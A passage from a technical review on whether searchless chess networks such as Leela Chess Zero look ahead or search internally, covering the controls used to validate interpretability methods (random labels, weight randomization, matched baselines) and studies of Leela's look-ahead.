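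Philosophers have also disputed the example. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behavior, not because of its internal processes. This disagreement matters less for optimizers, since the 2019 definition of an optimizer includes the internal process.

### Habits that look like planning

Neuroscience offers examples of compact mechanisms whose behavior looks like planning. Devaluation experiments produce little data per animal, so many researchers now study planning with the two-step task. On each trial, the subject chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30% of trials the destinations are swapped. In either state, the subject makes a second choice, which earns a reward with a probability that drifts between 25% and 75%.

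The rare swaps are meant to expose planning. Suppose a subject chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and gets a reward. A simple habit learner repeats A because a reward followed it. A planner switches to B because b now looks good and B usually leads there. The standard sign of planning is therefore an interaction between reward and transition type, in which a reward makes the subject more likely to repeat a choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

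Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, tested this sign on simulated agents. They had written the agents' algorithms, so they knew which ones planned and could use the others as negative controls in the strict sense.

They mostly used a simplified task suited to animals, with common transitions on 80% of trials, only one action in each second-stage state, and reward probabilities of 80% and 20% that swapped every 50 trials. These changes give planning an advantage. In the simplified task, their planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%. In the original task, the figures were 55.7% and 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found by simulation that planning brings no advantage in the original task.

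But in the simplified task the model-free learner also showed the sign of planning, although it took no account of transitions. The reason lay in what the learner preferred before each trial:

1. When it strongly preferred one action, that action was more often the correct one.
2. A correct action more often produced a reward after a common transition, or no reward after a rare one.
3. Trials with these outcomes were therefore disproportionately trials on which the learner already had a strong preference, and it repeated the choice because of that preference.

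The test for planning partly measured whether the agent already knew the right answer, which is the competence confound in a very simple system. Akam and colleagues confirmed that an existing correction works, which is to add a term to the regression for the tendency to repeat correct choices. This removed the false sign of planning from the model-free learner. It also reduced the planner's score by 32.3%, so the confound had been inflating the real planner's score too.

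Other non-planning agents passed even the corrected test. One followed a fixed rule based on the last trial, such as "after a reward in a, choose A; after no reward in a, choose B". Analyzing earlier trials exposed it, because they had no effect on its choices. A more refined agent, which Akam and colleagues called latent-state, kept a running estimate of which second state was currently more rewarding and mapped that estimate directly to an action. It earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices looked much like the planner's even in an analysis covering many past trials. Akam and colleagues could separate the two by fitting both models to the data and comparing the fits, but they had 10 simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a person in the original experiment completes about 200 trials.

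Akam and colleagues count the latent-state agent as non-planning because it never predicts which state an action will lead to. They accept that its estimate is already a simple model of the world, which could make the agent a less clean negative control, and they say that the distinction between model-based and model-free control may be more of a spectrum. They also do not think that their result overturns most of the human studies, in which people learn the structure of the task beforehand and have few trials in which to form such habits.

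Akam and colleagues suggested changing the task by occasionally reversing which action usually leads to which state, so that a fixed rule from recent rewards to actions stops working. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) adopted this design for that reason. It also cites evidence that people who practice the task extensively keep making apparently planned choices while doing a second demanding task, which normally disrupts planning. This suggests that people, too, can learn to make plan-like choices automatically.

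The interpretation of the version with fixed transitions remains unsettled. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) describes rats on such a task as planning. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), a study of 18 mice on a similar task, points out that knowing which port currently gives more reward is enough to determine the best first choice. The simulations therefore showed only that the usual evidence could not establish what the animals do.

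### Random labels for probes

The random-label control task described earlier was a response to a related problem in probing research. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* how much difference such a control can make.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" trained probes on the list of numbers that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word in a sentence. The probes had to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control, the paper gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these random categories correctly only by identifying the word and memorizing its category.

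| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have almost identical accuracy on the real task. But the control shows that the one with 1,000 hidden units could do nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because probes can identify the word more easily there.

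Control tasks became a standard baseline for probes, and Barez and colleagues still present them as one in 2026. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative, measuring how compactly a probe can transmit the labels, which does not require tuning the probe to be selective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on such a control, although other tests suggested that the method had little capacity to learn the task by itself. If a network's activations identify each word, they already contain much of what the control task requires, so a control meant to contain nothing relevant may still contain relevant information.

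Random labels also omit any confound that the experimenter does not build into them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a stricter control. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a given point in a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting which point an activation came from. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same point. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. A probe for search in chess could likewise be tested against labels shuffled only among positions of equal difficulty, so that it could not beat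 the control just by detecting which positions are easy.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's classification. People had often judged these maps by eye. If the network classified an image as a bird and the map showed a bird, the method seemed to work. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether the maps depended on the network at all.

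"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, changed substantially, as did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even with every weight randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. Such a map can outline a bird in a photo while containing no information about how the network recognized it.

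Visual inspection was also misleading in other cases. With a method called integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but a correlation with the original map that distinguished positive from negative values fell to about zero almost immediately.

Another of their tests comes closer to the control that a search detector needs. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Since the labels were meaningless, the network could only memorize them. It had the same design as the ordinary network, had seen the same images, and was nearly as accurate on the training set, but it used a different method. On new images it did no better than chance. A chess equivalent would fail in any position it had not seen, so a detector could tell it from a planner by skill alone.

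Randomizing the weights became a routine check for new saliency methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies it, but the verdicts on particular methods have held up less well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. It used images containing several objects and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, so a good map should highlight different objects for each network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these modified checks. The comparison is also more demanding in one respect, because both networks are trained on the same images and a method cannot pass merely by detecting that a network has been trained. The paper adds that the correct saliency map is generally unknown.

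### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and they often test this automatically. A language model is given examples in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict which words in other texts activate the feature. The feature is rated as more interpretable when these predictions are more accurate.

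In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word.

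For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower. A high score therefore did not show that the autoencoder had found anything the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the features that the average score did not reflect. Features in randomized models tended to respond to one particular word, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

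They concede that a random network still computes something. It may preserve structure already present in the text, and an autoencoder might describe that structure faithfully. The high scores on random models would then be correct, but they would not be evidence of learned concepts.

Heap and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to chess. They cite earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained transformers than with random ones. A method that failed the random-network test on language could therefore pass it on chess. But passing would show only that the method responds to something the network learned, which could be memorized heuristics rather than search.

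Researchers have since applied random baselines to interpretability tools as well as to the networks they study. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites this result as the reason for repeating its own analysis with a random dictionary.

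Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew the correct answer. In one setting, a common type of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but closely recovered only 3 of the features. Another type, trained on the same data, recovered 99.9% of them. The researchers could tell that one had failed and the other had succeeded only because they knew the correct features. A random baseline can show that a score is uninformative, but not which method is right.

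### From random to matched controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many results of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using standard statistics, found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper lists similar false findings that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods produced on random neural networks. It recommends comparing every finding with the results of the same analysis on randomized networks. It notes that 20 such networks are enough for a conventional significance test, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under 0.05.

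But it also calls correcting for these artifacts "a low bar". Complete randomization tests only whether a finding depends on training at all. To exclude a more specific rival explanation, a researcher needs a control suited to it, such as a network with only one block of layers randomized or a checkpoint saved partway through training.

In several fields, apparent results have disappeared under stricter controls. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined a network that was wired according to a brain map and seemed to learn faster than a randomly wired one. The advantage fell to nearly zero when both networks started from the same random initialization and each unit had the same number of connections in both. The original comparison had changed more than the wiring pattern. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models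 Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null model "one of the most consequential decisions in this work". It tests models of gene activity with increasingly strict comparisons, the strictest of which shuffles labels only among pairs of genes with similar levels of joint activity and similar numbers of connections. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses each control to test a particular alternative explanation and draws no wider conclusion from it.

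*PhysSAE* (2026) comes nearest to a control for competence. It tests whether the activations of networks trained to solve physics equations contain physically meaningful concepts. For each equation, it compares the trained network with 5 untrained ones and with networks trained successfully on other equations. A concept counts only if its score exceeds 95% of those from the comparison networks. Every concept passed an easier test, which shuffled the concept's values across the grid, because shuffling destroys smoothness and almost any network of this kind computes smooth functions. The networks trained on other equations also compute smooth functions, and they are good at their own tasks. The equivalent control for search would be a network that plays the same game equally well without searching.

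### When nobody knows what the control does

That comparison is useful only if the other means are known. A positive result on a searchless chess network may be an error or a real discovery. A negative result is just as ambiguous, since the detector may have missed a search.

This uncertainty can change the conclusion completely. Suppose that a share q of a set of supposed controls actually search, and that a detector again catches 95% of searching networks. The rate r at which it fires on the whole set is then

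r = 0.95q + (1 − q)f

Suppose the detector fires on 60% of the set. If none of the networks search, its false-positive rate f is 60%. If half of them search, f is 25%, and if 63% search, f is below 1%. The same observation therefore fits both a nearly useless detector and an almost perfect one. When the controls' mechanism is unknown, the test result mostly reflects the experimenter's assumption about q, the fraction of networks that search.

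Using the detector to remove searching networks from the control set would be circular, since it would then pass by definition. Testing it on increasingly strong players does not help much either. If its score rises with their ratings, the detector may be measuring skill, or stronger players may search more.

A control network whose mechanism is unknown cannot be used to measure a detector's false-positive rate, but it still has some use. If two detectors disagree about it, either at least one is wrong or they are measuring different things. It can also suggest where to look for further evidence, such as inputs on which a planner and a set of stored heuristics would behave differently.

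The earlier cases support this. Akam and colleagues had written the agents that their test misclassified, so they could tell that it had failed. Korznikov and colleagues could count the missing features because they had put them there. When researchers were less sure what a control contained, as with random labels that activations may partly encode or random transformers that preserve the structure of text, they disagreed about what it showed. A chess network trained on an engine's evaluations contains far more than either of these, and nobody wrote its algorithm. Researchers must either examine what it computes before using it as a negative control or build a comparable player that they know does not search because of how they constructed it.

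## Do searchless chess networks look ahead inside a single forward pass?

Researchers have studied the internal workings of one family of searchless chess networks in some detail, those of the engine Leela Chess Zero, run without its tree search. One of these networks does look ahead in difficult tactical positions, where it represents a move two turns ahead and uses it to choose its next move. The evidence that Leela networks also compare several lines is weaker, and no experiment so far has found a general search procedure. Nobody appears to have run the same experiments on the network that Ruoss and colleagues distilled from Stockfish.

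### Finding a future move in the activations

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

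In the puzzle described earlier, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so h4 is the target square of the third move. If the network looks ahead along this line, the activations on h4 should affect how much it favors the knight move, even though that move does not involve h4.

They tested this with activation patching, using activations from a slightly altered position. A program generated candidate positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or relocating another piece. It kept only changes that reduced Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but hardly affected how a much weaker chess network rated that move. Such a change ruins the tactic for a reason the weaker network does not detect.

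Jenner and colleagues then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. For a move with probability p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to bring 50% down to 37%. The third move's target had more than three times the effect, even though this comparison favors the other squares by picking the most influential of about 61 in each puzzle.

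The most important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, the only place where the inputs differ. In the middle layers it is the target square of the third move, and in the last layers the target square of the first move, from which the network reads that move's score. In the example, information seems to travel from h4 to g6.

One attention head, number 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), carries some of this information. Each head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting that single weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles,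 so the network must often use other routes or not depend on this information.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. In puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, they stopped the heads for the piece making that move from passing information out of its target square, except back to the square the piece came from. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, the network could still represent the move but would have trouble computing what a rook on h4 attacks. Blocking this information reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same intervention on heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

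Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. It gives each square y a score that depends on the activations h_y on that square and the activations h_1 on the first move's target:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

The probe learns the matrices U and V and predicts the square with the highest score. On puzzles it had not seen, it predicted the correct target square 92% of the time using activations from layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was correct 15% of the time.

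The random copy shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but that copy has learned nothing about chess. A trained network might make the third move easy to predict just by encoding which squares are useful for an attack. Probing a trained player of moderate strength would show how much of the 92% accuracy comes from ordinary chess knowledge. The patching results are stronger evidence of look-ahead, since they show that Leela's choice of move depends on what it stores about the future square.

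### How the choice of puzzles affects the result

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 of them, or 2.5%. They discarded a puzzle in any of these cases:

- A weak network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% to one of the solver's moves, which suggested that simple heuristics could find it.
- Leela gave less than 50% to one of the solver's moves.
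- The weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply, which meant that the line was not clearly forced.

The first rule removes positions in which nobody would need to look ahead. The second is needed because a puzzle has one correct line and many wrong ones, so if Leela fails, researchers do not know which future move to look for. The third rule makes it possible in principle to predict the third move. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at sample puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results.

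Because of these rules, the 92% applies only to difficult, forced lines that Leela solves. It does not measure how often Leela knows its move after next in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues claim only that some form of look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions, and they explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

The filters also favored one kind of tactic. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may specialize in sacrifices.

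A program that calculated the line step by step would also have to represent the opponent's reply. Yet patching the target square of that reply, the second move, had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. The second explanation fits sacrifices, which would be even better for White if Black had no good reply. The experiments show a link between White's present and future moves, but not the complete sequence of positions that a chess program would step through.

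### How far ahead?

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to the same Leela network, but with longer lines. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In the group labeled 112, the first and second moves land on one square and the third lands on another. In 11223, the first and second moves share a square, the third and fourth share another, and the fifth lands on a third square.

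The fifth move, the solver's third turn, affected Leela's first move in most groups. The effect was strong in group 11223 but barely visible in 11233, where the fourth move lands on the same square as the fifth. The seventh move, the solver's fourth turn, had a small effect, and a probe could predict it only slightly better from Leela than from a randomly initialized network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak.

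The probes also found the opponent's moves, often with high accuracy, but patching gave no sign that Leela's encoding of these moves had a significant direct effect on its choice. Nobody has shown how Leela uses this information.

A less direct way to study look-ahead is to compare weak and strong play. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. Litman switched off each attention head in turn and measured how much this changed the score of a given move. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the typical depth of the computation:

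center of mass = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the center of mass for forks (moves that attack the king and queen at once) moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network, depending on the piece. Litman compares this with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they become more expert.

A shift to deeper layers does not necessarily mean that the network is looking further ahead, though. The shift also occurred for quiet moves that threaten nothing, and for blunders that leave a piece to be captured, where it was between 0.21 and 0.32 layers. Litman also measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the best alternative move. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one and 0.12 for mates in three, a difference within the margin of error. If the deeper layers were extending a calculation, the extra shift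 should have been larger for longer mates. The study gives little evidence for or against look-ahead, and it concerns a network trained on human moves, while Leela learned from search.

### More than one line

Search requires looking ahead along more than one line, so Cruz also tested whether Leela does this, using puzzles where it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to have a predictable reply and follow-up. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, so that their effects could be told apart. About 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met these and other conditions.

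With two candidate lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and the same happened with the lines reversed. Attention head L12H12 seemed to pass information from the third move back to the first within each line separately. These results suggest that Leela represents the continuations of both candidate moves at once.

The results are weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines. Its move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. The same result would appear if the network processed each line independently and combined their scores only at the output. Choosing by score at the end might be enough to count as a very small search, if each score reflected an evaluation of where its line leads. Cruz's experiment shows that information about a later move contributes to the score, but it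 doesn't show that Leela evaluates the resulting position. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and they varied between groups.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approached the question with a newer Leela network called BT4. They trained sparse replacements for its attention and feed-forward layers, which split the computation into features much as a sparse autoencoder does. Lin and colleagues could switch off a feature and measure how the probability of a particular move changed. For the network's two favorite moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected each one and calculated the overlap:

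overlap = features on both lists / features on either list

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100, compared with 0.17% for random sets of features. The overlap was 1.63% in positions where the network strongly favored one move and 8.39% where it did not. Features on the same list also affected one another much more than features on different lists did. In positions where the network strongly favored one move, switching off an earlier feature changed later ones by an average of 67.1% within a list and 1.8% between lists.

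Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. They also point out that it suits the output design, which scores each move from its own pair of squares. A network that matched every move to stored patterns could have separate pathways for the same reason. The pathways have little effect on one another, so the candidates seem to develop almost independently. This also makes an elaborate search less likely, since in Monte Carlo tree search, for example, what the program learns about one line affects how much effort it spends on the others.

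One position from the same study is more direct evidence against reliable search. White can mate in one by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7.

BT4 had most of the information it needed. Some features represented the bishop's control of h7, and others the squares that Black's rook defended. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook-defense feature onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. BT4 was evidently using information about whether the capture would work.

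But its preference also depended on a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. A program that tried every move and checked for mate would have found the mating move with or without the pawn. Lin and colleagues trace the error to features that give too much weight to defense.

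This is a single position that the researchers chose as a case study. The ranking by itself would also be weaker evidence if the pawn capture wins too, because Leela's training does not teach it to find the fastest of several wins. The effect of the irrelevant pawn is harder to dismiss. At least in this position, BT4 does not reliably search even one move ahead. The same paper reports that, in another position, its method also recovered look-ahead of the kind that Jenner and colleagues had found, so a network can apparently look two turns ahead in one position and still underrate a mate in one in another.

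### Correct solutions that do not reach the output

Leela's middle layers can also produce the right move when its final output is a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a move from every layer of the same network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They switched off everything the later layers would add and sent the remaining activations to the policy output. Most layers produced recognizable chess preferences, with early ones favoring simple captures and later ones favoring checks and more complicated ideas.

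Sandmann and colleagues call a position a forgotten puzzle if a middle layer favored the correct solution but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the solution when given the correct first move. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

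A middle layer might get such a puzzle right without looking ahead, because the correct first move was a check in 76.9% of cases and a layer that favored checks would find many of these moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target was again unusually important in the middle layers. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had more effect than zeroing the head's other weights.

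A narrower test examined whether the network needed look-ahead to find the correct move. It used forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the next-to-last layer. Removing the one weight in L12H12 pushed the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead was necessary for some of the solutions. In the other 70%, the network either relied on other pathways or did not need look-ahead.

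In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it. Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a preference for safe play. Sacrifices usually fail in ordinary games, so a rule against them would be useful even if it sometimes rejected a winning one.

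To test this, they estimated how a small change in the activations would alter Leela's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations in one of the last layers in the direction that should weaken this preference. With this adjustment, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted Leela solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

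This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that Leela had worked out 71.7% of the solutions, because the adjustment also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and checks, so making any player less cautious should help it find some of them. The tests on L12H12 support the claim about lost look-ahead more directly.

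The forgotten puzzles are also evidence against the view that Leela is an optimizer that chooses the line whose outcome it rates highest. Sandmann and colleagues played both the correct move and Leela's preferred move, then used Leela's value output to evaluate the resulting positions. It gave the correct move the better winning chances in 97.0% of cases. A loop that ran the network once on each position and compared the values would therefore nearly always have rejected Leela's choice. The policy output, computed in a single pass, did not make equivalent use of the network's ability to evaluate those positions.

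When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so Leela was not just copying a mistake in its training method. The network has generally learned to imitate this search closely, but in these positions a rule of thumb overrides a result that the search would have kept.

### Does Leela calculate or recognize patterns?

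p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Leela may use future moves without anything like calculation. It may have learned to recognize patterns that extend over several moves.

After enough training, a network could learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when Black's king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. The network's choice would depend on whether the rook can use h4, so disturbing the activations on h4 would damage that choice. A probe could also find the rook move, because recognizing the pattern identifies that move. All the results of Jenner and colleagues could therefore appear without the network working through the moves.

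The two mechanisms should behave differently in unfamiliar positions. If no training game contained a bishop that blocks this mate, a network that relied on the pattern would sacrifice the knight anyway. A network that followed the line using general knowledge of how pieces move and block checks would detect that the bishop stops the mate.

To look for such a difference, p.b. used chess compositions, which are invented problems that seldom resemble positions from games. p.b. checked them with Stockfish and kept 1,895 that had exactly one winning move. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half. p.b. wanted to know whether Leela also estimated a high chance of winning, since a player who has calculated a forced mate should be very confident.

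Leela's average estimate of White's winning chances was around 40% in the mates it solved and around 30% in those it failed. When White had much less material than Black, the estimate fell to about zero even if Leela had picked the winning move. Its accuracy also did not fall as the mates became longer. These results suggest that Leela was more likely recognizing promising moves than looking ahead to the mate.

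One of the researchers behind the look-ahead study replied in the comments that many compositions may be so difficult that Leela finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to the solution. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a weak network could solve. p.b. replied that filtering the compositions this way would invite the complaint that the puzzles had been selected to be hard for this kind of network.

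Both objections are reasonable. The compositions show that Leela often finds winning moves without recognizing the win, but positions this unusual may be exactly where look-ahead fails. The Lichess puzzles are closer to what Leela was trained on, which makes look-ahead easier to find but harder to distinguish from recognition of familiar patterns. The post accepts that its results would also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on look-ahead. The look-ahead researcher thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, but disagreed that the compositions could rule out a larger role.

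They disagreed mainly about whether there is a clear boundary. p.b. held that a network that learned a real search algorithm should at some point need less stored knowledge, and that Leela has not reached that point. The look-ahead researcher described a continuum from a literal lookup table to a brute-force tree search without heuristics, with Leela far from both ends. On that view, the useful question is how widely the network reuses the same mechanism.

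Cruz's results give evidence on both sides of that question. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs on moves one to three or on moves three to five. Separately memorized tactics would not require this, so the head seems to do something fairly general. But different heads matter for different types of puzzle. L12H12 is more important when the line ends in mate, while another head, L12H17, is more important when it does not. In two of the groups of three-move puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

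A more decisive test would control what the network learns. One of p.b.'s ideas is to train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, leaving one type of tactic out of the mate-prediction examples but not the move examples. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still predict these mates, while one that has only memorized which patterns lead to mate should miss them. Even this test could mislead if the two outputs share most of their computation, because what the network learns about danger to the king from the move examples might help it predict mates without looking ahead. Nobody seems to have run the test.

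For an optimizer detector, whether Leela searches matters more than whether it looks ahead. If Leela recognizes a pattern that includes a particular future rook move, and that information changes its choice, it looks ahead in the weak sense used here. The patching experiments support look-ahead in this sense for one line in selected puzzles. A search would also have to evaluate alternatives, and the work on parallel lines has not shown that Leela does more than score familiar patterns side by side.

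### From Leela to the student of Stockfish

All of these experiments except the work on Maia-3 used Leela networks, and most used the same network. That network, like Leela-CF, learned from self-play games with tree search. The student of Stockfish instead learned Stockfish's evaluations of moves in human games.

Like Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to the student. Neither group tested this, and there appears to be no published study that did, so it would be a mistake to treat look-ahead in the student as an established finding. Related work has found signs of planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, so Leela is not the only network with such evidence.

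These differences could make lookahead more or less likely. An engine's evaluation of a move depends on what happens many moves later, so looking ahead could help a network predict it. But the student's main version scores one candidate move per pass, so it does not need to compare different first moves within a pass, as Leela might. Any internal search would have to compare possible replies to the given move, or different continuations after those replies.

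Researchers would also have to adapt the experiments. Leela's output scores each move using that move's own pair of squares, which led Jenner and colleagues to look for future moves on their target squares. The student's output is a winning probability for a move already in the input, so it gives researchers no similar reason to look at particular squares. This may not be a serious obstacle, since Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they measured the effects on Leela's value output, which does not score individual moves.

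Until someone does this work, the mechanism of the network trained to imitate Stockfish remains unknown. Leela is a poor negative control for a different reason. It looks ahead in some positions, so a positive result from a detector that responds to look-ahead may be correct.

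## Where do searchless networks stop behaving like planners?

The main evidence about how the Stockfish-imitating network works internally is how it plays. Ordinary positions provide little evidence, just as the map-reading and table-reading robots behaved alike until someone blocked a corridor.

Researchers have tried shuffling the starting position, lengthening the winning line, varying the amount of computation and, in one variant of chess, changing the goal. Each change should affect a program that searches differently from one that relies on stored heuristics, but not reliably. A program that searches can fail in unfamiliar positions if its learned evaluation is inaccurate there, and a broad enough set of heuristics can succeed in them.

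### Unfamiliar positions

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The rules and the goal stay the same, apart from some adjustments to castling. A network that searches can generate moves and follow their consequences from any position, so it should lose little strength. A network that relies on stored heuristics should lose more, because it learned many of them with the pieces on their usual squares.

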